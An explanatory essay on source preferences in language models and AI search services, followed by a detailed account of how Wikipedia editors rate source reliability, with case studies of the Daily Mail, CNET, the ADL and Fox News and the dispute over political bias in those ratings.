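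Some of these preferences followed expertise. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other results were less sensible. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Some models favoured accounts with fewer followers, unlike the models that Schuster and colleagues tested. Several also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. Asking models directly to rank sources can also mislead, because the rankings they gave often differed from those implied by their choices.

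In the most recent experiment, Song, Park and colleagues (*Source Preference in the Wild*, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Each model searched the web, received up to ten results and selected from them. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

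Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most frequent sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 pairs of model and site showed a statistically significant preference for or against the site. The favoured sites had a median advantage of 15 percentage points over an average site, and the avoided ones had a median disadvantage of 18. These preferences were largely the same across models. For instance, all 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

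Song and colleagues next looked at pairs in which one result met exactly one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the models chose the worse one 68% of the time at the median. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

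To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers swapped the sources of two results and left the titles and text unchanged. In every model and domain, the same text did better with the favoured name, by between 2.5 and 64.7 points. The name by itself therefore affected the choice, although it can still be evidence of something that neither the text nor the listed requirements include, such as easy returns at a good shop.

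The study also shows how such a habit could arise. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose between products from pairs of invented shops, rewarding them only for picking the better product. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. They had learned a fair generalization about the shop and applied it where it no longer helped. Models could learn to favour a newspaper that is usually right in the same way.

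Choosing a hotel is different from believing a claim, so these percentages don't apply to factual answers. But the study does address the objection that the earlier experiments used old or small models. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so there is little reason to expect the effect to fade as models improve.

### Political lean in news citations

Names matter in news too, where reputations are often partisan. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, paired left-leaning and right-leaning reports on the same events from 2024, using labels from AllSides, a website that rates the political lean of American media. Five models, among them GPT-4o, answered 1,340 questions from these pairs and cited the reports they used. The researchers measured the balance with an index:

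CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

A score of zero means an even split between left- and right-leaning citations. The models all leaned left, scoring between 4.97 and 10.64. The highest score corresponds to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. This skew is modest in any one answer but consistent. Standard retrieval methods, including the word-matching method BM25, showed much smaller systematic skews, or none, on the same articles.

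When the researchers removed the outlets' names, the skew shrank but did not quite disappear. When they swapped the names between the two reports, it almost entirely reversed, so the models were responding mainly to who had published a report. GPT-4o classified outlets as left or right with 99.84% accuracy from their names alone, but with only 63.63% accuracy from an article's text.

Khan and colleagues found much the same using 3,855 news events, each with three reports from the left, centre and right. Most of their models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which stories the models selected. In a fact-checking test, *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that when ChatGPT and Claude used outlets on the researchers' list, they drew mostly on the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN. The pattern was less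 clear for Gemini, which nearly always went outside the list.

These results don't show whether the models favoured the more reliable outlets. AllSides labels describe political lean, not accuracy, and if one group were more accurate than the other, even a system that weighted sources perfectly would produce a result other than zero. The swaps do show that a report gained or lost citations because it carried another outlet's name, which is a separate problem. Dai and colleagues advise against simply hiding the names, since that would also remove a useful sign of which publishers are reputable.

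### What AI search services cite

Users of commercial services see the combined effect of the search engine, the reranker and the model. For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, and to ordinary Google and Bing. They built the queries largely from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025.

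The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the ordinary search engines returned 10.3 on their first page. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers and Gemini nothing in 38%. Of all the web domains that appeared, 37% were cited only by the AI services and 38% appeared in both groups. Apart from ChatGPT, the AI services tended to cite less-visited sites than Google and Bing did. The pages they cited were also easier to read on average, though readability is not evidence of accuracy.

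The researchers measured credibility with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets and some other sites. The AI services did no better overall than ordinary search. Most scored between Google and Bing, and Gemini scored lowest.

Gemini's score depends heavily on Wikipedia's rating, because Wikipedia accounted for 41% of Gemini's citations to rated sites. Media Bias/Fact Check's rating put Wikipedia slightly below the midpoint of the researchers' scale, and a higher rating would noticeably improve Gemini's score. Bing's high score has a similar weakness, since 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com itself. An audit of this kind measures whether a service's citations match one organization's opinion of websites, so its reliability depends on how sound that opinion is.

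It also leaves open whether the cited pages support the answers, which is what Xu and colleagues tested for Google's AI Overviews.

### What developers ask for

Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version included "Assume an objective point of view" among the defaults that users can change, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to use good judgement about the material it receives, for example by being sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. Google gives the people who evaluate its search results guidelines built around experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, and treats trust as the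 most important.

Such standards would recommend roughly the order that Schuster and colleagues found, with institutions above anonymous accounts. They would not recommend letting repetition sway a model, or choosing a worse result because of the name attached to it. They are also too general to settle hard cases, such as how much a government label should count when the government is a party to the dispute.

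A general request for neutrality seems to do little by itself. Telling models not to favour any source barely changed their selections in Khan and colleagues' news test, and asking for unbiased citations increased the skew in nearly all of Dai and colleagues' tests. Specific instructions worked better. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to put price first when choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Song and colleagues found that telling models that a web address had no bearing on price changed almost nothing, whereas telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference for the other shop in all five models tested. But that second instruction replaces one assumption about a shop with another, which may be just as wrong.

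Developers can also train a model towards a written standard, which goes further than putting it in a prompt. Song and colleagues trained three small models that initially chose Amazon over other shops 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the models chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time.

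## Reliability ratings: how Wikipedia's editors grade sources

Language models learn to prefer some sources over others during training, and nobody can look up the reasons. Wikipedia's editors argue about sources in public and record the outcome as a reliability rating, a general judgement of how much to rely on what a source publishes. A retrieval system could look up the rating almost instantly, and a user could read the argument behind it. Whether the system should use these ratings depends on what they mean, which sources have them, and how often the editors are right.

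### What the guideline asks of a source

Under Wikipedia's reliable sources guideline, a source should be independent of its subject as well as have a reputation for accuracy. A company's press release about its own product isn't independent, even if every word is true, while a magazine that bought the product and tried it out may be. Whether two sources are independent of each other is a separate question, which affects how much their agreement proves.

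Editorial oversight means that someone other than the writer can question a story or stop it before it appears. Wikipedia's page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* also lists error-correction among the marks of a generally reliable source, so published corrections count in a newspaper's favour. Every outlet makes mistakes, and one that never admits any probably isn't looking for them. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a source is questionable if it has a poor reputation for checking facts, lacks meaningful editorial oversight, or has an apparent conflict of interest.

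Most of these criteria concern how a publisher works rather than how often it is right, because nobody has counted the errors in most newspapers. Anyone can find out whether a site has editors and prints corrections, but a publisher can pretend to have this kind of oversight.

### From an argument to a rating

Editors suspected such a show at Healthline, a popular health website whose articles named medical reviewers. They debated it in May 2023 on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where anyone can raise doubts about a source (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 409*, 2023). One editor looked up the reviewers and found that a yoga instructor had approved an article on unblocking chakras. Another checked Healthline's pages on the conditions they knew best and found an error on the Tourette syndrome page, which said that people with the diagnosis often have both a motor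 and a vocal tic, when the diagnosis requires both. A third editor defended the site. He thought its pages on epilepsy and tuberous sclerosis were fine, and when others pointed out two wrong sentences about genes, he accepted the errors but called them minor. Editors deprecated Healthline that July, agreeing that it should generally not be cited.

Editors who knew some of the answers were applying the track-record test that Goldman recommended. But they did not measure Healthline's reliability, because nobody drew a random sample of its articles or counted the errors in a rival site for comparison. Some of their arguments weren't about accuracy. One editor wrote that Wikipedia is big enough to keep such sites in business by citing them, and another wrote that a better source exists for every imaginable use. The second argument gives an encyclopedia editor with time to search a good reason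 to avoid such sites, but it is weaker for a retrieval system that has already searched and found nothing better.

Since 2018, English Wikipedia's editors have indexed these debates in the perennial sources list. A source normally qualifies after two significant discussions or one request for comment, which is a formal, archived discussion that an editor called the closer summarizes. A noticeboard discussion counts as significant if at least three editors comment on the source's reliability, or only two if the heading names the source. Each entry has a status, links to the discussions, the year of the latest one, and a short summary of what editors concluded.

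### The five categories

| Category | Editors' judgement | What happens to a new citation |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Reliable in most cases within its areas of expertise | Editors accept it unless someone has a strong argument against it |
| No consensus | Marginal, or usable only in some circumstances | Editors decide case by case |
| Generally unreliable | Questionable in most cases | Editors normally look for a better source, and never use this one for information about a living person |
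| Deprecated | Generally unreliable, as agreed in a request for comment | Software usually warns the editor or undoes the edit |
| Blacklisted | Persistently abused, usually by spammers | Software refuses to save the edit |

For the first three categories, enforcement depends on people noticing problems. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes how software helps enforce the fourth. If an unregistered user, or one whose account is less than seven days old, adds a link to a deprecated source, a program called XLinkBot typically removes it. An editor with an older account gets a warning from an edit filter, software that inspects changes before they are saved. The editor can save the edit anyway, but the filter tags it so that others can find it. Editors can't save a link to a blacklisted site unless an administrator has put that specific link on a whitelist.

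The five categories don't form a single scale, so scores from 5 down to 1 would misrepresent them. The blacklist is separate from deprecation and was built to stop spam, and a site can be on it for reasons that have little to do with truth. For example, editors blacklisted City-Data and its sister sites for republishing other publishers' encyclopedias without permission, though the copied text may be accurate. "No consensus" covers both sources that editors agree are good only for certain purposes and sources that some editors trust and others reject, and a middle score would describe neither kind well.

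The status also leaves out details that the summary explains. Editors rate one of the main preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, as generally unreliable, but they make an exception for papers by established experts. A system that dropped everything with that status would lose a great deal of current science. Sometimes the status and summary conflict. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/7*, a 2025 copy of the list, gives the website Science-Based Medicine the status "no consensus" after a request for comment that year, but the summary still begins by calling the site generally reliable.

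### What the list leaves out

Editors insist that the list is not a set of pre-approved sources or of banned ones to remove on sight. A generally reliable newspaper can still be the wrong source for an exceptional claim or for medical advice. Almost any source can support an uncontroversial statement about itself. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) gives the example of X, formerly Twitter, which editors consider generally unreliable but accept as a source for people's statements about themselves. The guidance on the deprecated sources page is likewise to review existing citations one by one instead of deleting them wholesale.

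Wikipedia's editors have not rated most of the web. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a study of Wikipedia and a machine-written rival, counts 880 domains on the list. It found that 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations go to generally reliable sources, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. The other 84% or so go to sources that are deprecated, lack a consensus or are not on the list. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, only 23% of English Wikipedia's articles cite a listed source.

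The list covers sources whose reliability editors have disputed, so its gaps are not random. A source may be missing because it is so good that nobody doubted it, because it is so bad that nobody tried to use it, or because it covers a niche subject. According to the list's instructions, a source's absence therefore implies nothing about its reliability. A retrieval system that gave listed sources a bonus would favour a disputed newspaper over a specialist journal that nobody had questioned.

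### Editors' complaints

Some editors think the list now covers more than it was meant to. In September 2024, one of them wrote on Wikipedia's perennial sources talk page (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*) that the list was too long and included sources that nobody seriously disputes, such as the BBC and the satirical site *The Onion*. The editor also objected that some entries rested on discussions more than ten years old, or on the opinions of fewer than five people, and proposed requiring at least three discussions within the past five or ten years, each with at least five editors commenting on the source's reliability.

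Others objected that a long list is easy to search, and that not everyone has heard of *The Onion*. A lack of recent discussion could mean that a rating was working, since the list exists to save people from repeating old arguments. One editor predicted that if the BBC disappeared from the list, people acting in bad faith would use its absence to attack well-sourced text. The proposer withdrew the stricter criteria two days later and suggested an open-ended vote on whether to change the list, but the suggestion drew little enthusiasm. A later contributor wanted the list reformed or even abolished, complaining that editors used it as an excuse to remove citations in bulk.

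Editors have made smaller repairs. The list marks an entry as stale if the noticeboard has not discussed the source for four calendar years, although editors should generally assume that the old rating still holds. Editors can also revisit ratings that rest on little discussion. In December 2024 an editor asked why the German tabloid *Bild* was marked unreliable after only three discussions with few participants, and the next day another opened a request for comment to settle it. By 2025 editors had divided the table into numbered subpages, one of which, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1*, records a corrected mistake. Editors had deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine in 2019 along with a batch of sites linked to Russian disinformation, and it had also been blacklisted. In 2020 someone pointed out that the original discussion never named the channel, so editors reversed the blacklisting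 and settled on "generally unreliable" instead.

The 2024 argument exposed a conflict between two uses of the list. An index of past disputes can be short and can leave out the BBC, but a reference table for people and programs should be as complete as possible. Retrieval systems need the reference table, but they would be using a list that grew out of the index. Wikipedia has already had trouble with this kind of reuse. A separate guide for editors who check new pages sorts sources into three tiers, based on one person's reading of noticeboard discussions. Other editors built those tiers into their scripts without further scrutiny. A contributor to the 2024 discussion said the guide's author had never intended this.

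### The *Daily Mail*

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid with one of the most popular news websites in English, was the first source that Wikipedia deprecated. In a February 2017 request for comment, editors concluded that the paper had a "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". They would no longer cite it in most cases or use its coverage as a sign that a topic deserved an article. They could still cite it when writing about the paper itself.

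Deprecating the *Mail* went further than ignoring it, because editors may assume that a story is wrong if it appears there and not in a more reliable source. That inference is sensible for a sensational story that every other newsroom would want to print, but less sensible for a local inquest that only one reporter attended, since nobody would expect other papers to cover it.

Opponents argued that the *Mail* was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. The closing statement recorded the second point, and the list still includes a note about it. The newspaper strongly contested the ban. An editorial in *The Times* suggested that Wikipedia's editors were motivated more by dislike of the *Mail*'s opinions than by concern for accuracy. Wikipedia's ratings still attract similar charges of political bias. Jimmy Wales defended the decision, saying the paper ran stories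 that weren't true. Editors upheld the decision in another request for comment in 2019, and later proposals to deprecate a source usually borrow its wording.

The objection that reliability varies by subject has some force. A tabloid can invent quotations from celebrities and still print the right football scores, and some editors make this case for *The Sun*, which Wikipedia deprecated in 2019. A single rating for a whole newspaper can't show such differences. This matters little for Wikipedia, because other papers print the football scores too.

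### CNET before and after

The technology website CNET shows how a rating can go out of date. Editors considered it generally reliable until the marketing company Red Ventures bought it in 2020. In November 2022 CNET began using AI to produce articles quickly, many of them with factual errors and with links that earned the company a commission. After this became public, editors downgraded it in February 2023. They now divide its history into three periods:

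- **Before October 2020:** generally reliable.
- **October 2020 to October 2022:** no consensus, because editors thought that standards had slipped under the new owner.
- **From November 2022:** generally unreliable.

A CNET review from 2015 keeps its good rating, since nothing that happened in 2022 could make it less accurate. Across the list, when a source changes, the new rating does not cover what it published before. For example, editors deprecated the Russian news site Lenta.ru only for articles from March 12, 2014 onwards, and have no consensus on the earlier ones.

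A reliability rating therefore applies to a source during a particular period, and a retrieval system that stores one score per web domain will either overrate CNET's later articles or underrate its earlier ones. The system needs each page's publication date and a recent copy of the ratings. Editors took about three months to respond to CNET's AI articles, and any system using an older copy of the list would have treated new articles as reliable for longer. Anyone who buys a respected website benefits from its reputation for at least that long. The last period in CNET's rating also has no end date. Red Ventures no longer owns CNET, and if the site improves, its rating will be too low until editors reconsider it.

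### Whether the ratings change what editors cite

The best evidence that ratings affect citations comes from Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*. They recorded when editors added and removed 4.2 million citations to listed sources. For deprecated and blacklisted sources, they compared how long citations lasted in the year before the source got its label and in the year after. The median lifespan fell from 146 days to 45, and the 75th percentile fell by about two months.

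The label may not explain the whole effect. The study had no control group of equally bad sources that editors had left unlabelled, and a source gets its label just when many editors are paying attention to it. Warnings and automatic reverts often arrive with the label, so it is hard to separate the effect of persuading editors from the effect of the software. Lifespan in this sense also leaves out citations that nobody removed. Baigutanova and colleagues excluded the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* from the main analysis because their status had long been disputed, and citations to those two tended to last.

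Another comparison helps make up for the lack of a control group. Before 2018, 0.95% of articles cited at least one of the 54 domains that editors later deprecated or blacklisted. By March 2022, the figure was 0.17%. Over the same period, the share of articles citing any of 791 dubious sites on a list by the media scholar Melissa Zimdars stayed at 0.65%. If editors had become stricter about all sources, both figures should have fallen. The editors' own list apparently led them to focus on the sources it named.

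The effect on Wikipedia as a whole was small because deprecated and blacklisted sources made up less than 1% of citations in the average article throughout the 2010s. In the most-viewed articles, that share began to fall in 2016, two years before the list existed. The study also didn't test whether the remaining citations supported the text, so it can't show that articles became more accurate.

### Whether other raters agree

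The evidence on whether the ratings are correct is less direct. *High level of agreement across different news domain quality ratings* (2022) compared six sets of ratings of news sites by fact-checkers and researchers, and found that they generally correlated highly. This suggests that careful raters of news outlets tend to reach similar conclusions, which is mildly reassuring about Wikipedia's editors too. But raters who all look for editors, corrections and named authors will agree even about a site where those signs are misleading, so their agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

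Wikipedia's editors are wary of professional raters. In 2022 they reached no consensus on AllSides, partly because some of its ratings come from surveys of users. Several of the experiments on language models relied on AllSides' political labels. The editors agreed not to use Ad Fontes Media's chart of media bias in articles, because they regard it as self-published and question its methods.

Language models can also rate any site at almost no cost. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and with Media Bias/Fact Check. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 consistently identified the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse in the middle of the range. Among sources that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as having medium credibility, GPT-4o mini classed 75% as unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini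 was more balanced. The models also rated some outlets higher or lower than NewsGuard did, depending on the outlets' politics. Newer models may do better, but even close agreement would be hard to interpret, since a model may be repeating professional ratings, or Wikipedia's, from its training data.

Unknown sites cause a different problem. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes how Llama 3.3 gave a low credibility rating to gooddaytemple.com, a new site that it had no information about. Its stated reasons were that it could find no track record, credentials or clear purpose. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates the site low, so the answer counted as correct, but the model would presumably have given an honest new site the same rating.

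Caution towards an unknown site is reasonable when publishing is so easy, but it is a mistake to record "no information" and "known to be bad" as the same rating. One good article should raise a system's rating of a site with no history more than its rating of a site with a hundred documented fabrications. Wikipedia's editors keep the two categories separate by leaving unknown sites off their list.

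### What Wikimedia supplies to AI companies

Companies can get some reliability data from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, which delivers Wikipedia's content in a form that software can process easily. Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined Amazon, Google and Meta as partners by January 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026). Wikimedia Enterprise attaches what it calls credibility signals to each article and suggests using them for training language models and for retrieval. These signals describe Wikipedia's own articles and edits and don't rate outside websites.

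Two of the scores concern references, as Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* explains. The first, reference need, estimates how much of an article lacks the citations it ought to have. Baigutanova and colleagues defined an early version of it:

reference need = 1 − (sentences with a citation, among those that need one) / (all sentences that need one)

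A machine-learning model decides which sentences need a citation. If it picks out 22 sentences and 7 of them have no citation, the score is 7/22, or about 0.32.

The second score, reference risk, estimates how unreliable the existing citations are. In the 2023 study, it was the proportion of citations to sources that the perennial sources list marked as deprecated or blacklisted, so it missed unreliable sources that weren't on the list. The version that Wikimedia now supplies draws on factors such as a domain's "survival probability", roughly how likely citations to that domain are to stay in articles, so it also covers sources that nobody has formally discussed. But it measures what editors leave in place, and a citation can stay because it is good or because nobody has checked it. The score also combines all the references on a page, so it can't show which ones are weak.

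Other signals show whether administrators have restricted editing, whether the article concerns breaking news, how experienced the latest editor is, and how likely others are to undo the latest change. Wikimedia's sample data for the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics gives a 72% chance that the latest change will be undone. Someone with 1,632 previous edits made that change, trying to simplify one cell of a table. Editors undo changes for many reasons besides falsehood, so a high probability is a reason to wait for a later version or check the previous one, but it isn't evidence that the article is wrong.

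Wikimedia Enterprise also links each paragraph to the references cited in it, with their titles, dates and web addresses in separate fields. These references are perhaps the most useful data for a retrieval system, more useful than any score, because the system can use them to find and open the source behind a statement.

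## Consensus: how disputes over sources are settled

A rating on the perennial sources list is only as good as the argument behind it. Editors settle these arguments by consensus, which under Wikipedia's consensus policy is a judgement about which side has the better arguments, given the site's policies and guidelines. Consensus requires neither unanimity nor a majority vote, so a well-argued minority can win. Editors usually disregard objections such as "I just don't like it".

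The number of people on each side still matters in practice. Wikipedia's "Wisdom of the crowd" page, which is an essay by editors and not a policy, argues that a stronger case persuades more people, so the number on each side shows which case is stronger, especially in a large discussion. That is fair if the participants weighed the evidence for themselves. But if thirty people write that a newspaper is disgusting and five document stories it made up, the closer (the person who sums up the discussion) should rely on the five. This gives the closer a good deal of discretion.

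### From the talk page to the Arbitration Committee

Most disagreements end without a formal procedure. Editors presume that a change has consensus until someone alters or undoes it, and then they discuss it on the article's talk page. If two editors can't agree, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a non-binding opinion. Larger groups can ask for a moderator at the dispute resolution noticeboard, or raise the matter on a specialist board such as the reliable sources noticeboard.

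A request for comment puts a neutrally worded question to a wider group, and a closer then sums up the result. Slashdot's *A Third of Wikipedia Discussions Are Stuck in Forever Beefs* reported in 2018 that about a third of Wikipedia discussions stay unresolved. An editor who thinks the closer misread a discussion can ask the closer to reconsider, and then request a review on the administrators' noticeboard. Reviewers judge whether the closing statement was a reasonable summary and are not supposed to reargue the original question. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, a closing statement about a source stands until a newer request for comment overturns it, unless it is clearly out of date.

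The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors elected by the community. It can punish misconduct and interpret policy, but it doesn't settle disputes over content. The committee could ban someone for using several accounts to pack a discussion of Fox News, for example, but not rule on how reliable Fox News is. No person or body on Wikipedia has that power, so a dispute about a source can end unresolved.

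The consensus policy therefore sets defaults for discussions that end in disagreement. Editors usually keep the article as it was before the disputed change. But they often remove contentious material about living people, and they remove disputed external links until there is agreement to include them. Retrieval systems also need defaults, because they often have to answer before anyone has settled which source is right. They could require more agreement before repeating an accusation against a named person than before repeating the height of a bridge.

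### The Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organization that campaigns against antisemitism and tracks hate groups. After a request for comment in 2020, Wikipedia's editors rated it generally reliable, but noted that some of them considered it biased on Israel and Palestine.

In March 2024, during the war in Gaza, an editor questioned that rating on the noticeboard. The editor objected that people kept citing the ADL's good rating in arguments about the conflict. No particular article had prompted the question, according to *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 434* (2024). Another editor cited a *Guardian* report that ADL staff had resigned and that its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, had put opposition to Israel on a par with white supremacy as a source of antisemitism.

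A formal request for comment opened on April 7. The editor who started it split the question by topic because, as *Reliable sources/Noticeboard* (2024) records, the answers might well differ. About 120 editors took part over two months. The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* counts more than 650 comments and nearly 67,000 words. The answers did differ:

| Subject | Editors' conclusion |
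|---|---|
| The Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic | Generally unreliable |
| Antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved | Roughly reliable, with the list's middle rating |
| The ADL's database of hate symbols | Reliable for whether a symbol exists and for simple facts about it, but not for its history |
| Other subjects, including American hate groups and extremism | Generally reliable |

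An administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" and had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it. Editors also objected that the ADL had begun to classify some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents and relied on a definition of antisemitism that critics consider too broad.

The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimize the organization, and more than 40 Jewish organizations criticized the decision. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, warned that American Jews worried about rising antisemitism would face a real problem if journalists also began to ignore the ADL's data. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in how editors classify sources.

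Several news reports treated the discussion as a vote. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that an overwhelming majority had voted to deem the ADL unreliable on antisemitism as well, and that a formal declaration would follow. The closing statement said roughly the opposite about antisemitism unconnected with Israel. The Wikipedian reports that in a survey taken midway through the debate, slightly more than half of the editors leaned towards rating the ADL reliable in some form. JTA also wrote that the ADL was now grouped with the *National Enquirer* and Newsmax, but editors had deprecated those two outlets and not the ADL.

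Part of this dispute was about definitions, which a reliability rating handles badly. If the ADL records a protest accurately and counts it as an antisemitic incident, the total may be right under the ADL's definition but mislead a reader who has another one in mind. A retrieval system could tell the user more by giving the number with its definition than by leaving the number out, but that would not deal with the unretracted misinformation.

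Rating the ADL by topic may also have missed a difference between its leaders and its research team. The historian James Loeffler told *USA Today* that the two were sending different messages, and that the leaders' statements were much less disciplined. If he is right, editors might have kept more of the ADL's useful work by rating its research reports separately from its public statements.

### Fox News

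Editors held their first major discussion of Fox News in 2010 and concluded that it was politically biased but generally reliable. An outlet can be both, since one that reports every crime by immigrants and no other crimes could be accurate in each story and still give a badly distorted picture overall. In later debates, editors often tried to separate bias from reliability, which they treated as a matter of accuracy and fact-checking.

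By July 2020 Wikipedia editors could no longer agree that Fox News was generally reliable on politics and science. Critics pointed to coverage playing down the COVID-19 pandemic, alleged misinformation about climate change, and stories about British "no-go zones" for non-Muslims, which do not exist. CNN (2020) reports that a panel of three volunteer administrators found "no consensus regarding the reliability" of Fox. Editors were to use it with caution for contentious claims in those fields, but its rating on other subjects stayed the same.

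Another request for comment opened on July 30, 2022. *Discussion report* (2022), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, says it grew to 637,011 bytes, which is enough text to fill a long novel. *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385* contains the arguments and the closing statement. Editors who wanted a lower rating cited manipulated images, failed fact checks and a blurred line between news and opinion. Their opponents replied that many of the errors were in headlines, which Wikipedia already treats as unreliable, or on television shows that the discussion did not cover, and that every news outlet makes some mistakes.

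One editor argued that selective coverage was irrelevant to the rating because, if Fox ignored a scandal, other outlets would report it and Wikipedia would cite them. This is a good argument when applied to an encyclopedia whose editors can keep looking for sources. It is weaker when applied to a retrieval system that passes only five chunks to its model, because all five may come from outlets that left out the same information.

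Editors on the other side argued that checking whether a particular Fox story is sound takes the work of finding a better source, and that an editor who has found one should cite it instead.

On September 22 the closer found a consensus that Fox was marginally reliable on politics and science, and generally not good enough to support exceptional claims. The 2020 discussion had left Fox with the same middle rating because editors disagreed about it, whereas in 2022 they agreed that it was not generally reliable. A retrieval system that stored only the rating would have recorded no change, although the evidence behind the rating was different.

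In the closing statement, the closer also said he had given somewhat less weight to complaints about Fox's talk shows, because the shows are clearly opinion, but that this had not affected the result. He noted that the reliable sources guideline gives very little guidance on how reliable a source has to be. Two editors could agree about every error Fox had made and still disagree about its rating. He declined to forbid further discussions but asked editors to consider how much effort those discussions take.

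They held another one in 2023, and by June 2024 the list rated Fox generally unreliable on politics and science. In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 472* (2025), an editor asked whether this rating covered political reporting by local television stations that Fox owns. Someone replied that the 2022 decision had excluded affiliated stations and the 2023 one had not mentioned them. Stories copied from Fox News were probably covered, but a station's own reporting was not.

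### The charge of political bias

Conservative critics see the Fox decision as part of a pattern. In 2025 the Media Research Center, an American conservative group, called the perennial sources list a blacklist biased against conservative media. A column in The Daily Signal (2025) complains that editors consider CNN, MSNBC, and left-leaning magazines such as *Mother Jones* and *The Nation* generally reliable, but Fox and Newsmax unreliable. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, proposed reforms in 2025 that included abolishing source blacklists, ending decision-making by consensus, and allowing competing articles on the same topic.

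Other critics question the list's legitimacy. The journalist Ashley Rindsberg said a single influential editor created it. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* objects that no panel or commission of editors created the list, and argues that Wikipedia repackages mainstream journalism as neutral fact.

Together these complaints make a serious argument. Editors judge an outlet's reputation largely by what other outlets and fact-checkers report about it. If the trusted outlets share a political outlook, they will notice their opponents' errors more readily than their own. Editors who rely on those reports, even in good faith, will then lower the opponents' ratings and remove sources that might have exposed the trusted outlets' shared errors. Something similar happened in the 2022 Fox discussion, where the editor proposing the downgrade cited articles about Fox's newsroom from the *New York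 Times* and the *Daily Beast*. Another participant pointed out that the *Daily Beast* had the same middle rating as Fox.

Defenders reply that left-leaning outlets get poor ratings too. Editors have deprecated Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News, and they rate Daily Kos and AlterNet generally unreliable. They also rate the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *The Times* generally reliable, though all three have conservative opinion pages. Beutler Ink's *Who Gets to Define What’s “Reliable” on Wikipedia?* notes that Breitbart is restricted for publishing editors' personal details and repeatedly spamming Wikipedia, as well as for its falsehoods. The Wikipedian's *The Right’s War on Wikipedia is Just a Repackaging of its War* accepts that the ratings favour left-leaning outlets to some extent, but objects that the Media Research Center never asked why. One possible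 reason is that the right-leaning outlets that editors marked down were less accurate.

We can't decide between these explanations by listing examples, because biased editors could still deprecate the worst sites on their own side, and an uneven list could be the work of fair editors. A better test would compare error rates among outlets with the same rating. If independent checkers found errors in 10% of stories from right-leaning outlets rated generally unreliable, and in 20% of stories from left-leaning outlets with that rating, this would suggest that editors hold the right to a stricter standard. The checkers should come from across the political spectrum and should not know which outlet published each story. They should also concentrate on outlets near the boundary between two ratings, since one side may have more extreme cases, which would distort the averages.

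In *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza analysed nearly 30 million citations and found that Wikipedia's choice of news sources had a moderate but systematic liberal lean. The lean remained when they controlled for the outlets' factual reliability, which suggests that differences in accuracy don't fully explain it. However, they studied which sources editors cite, not how editors rate them, and the reliability ratings they used could themselves be biased.

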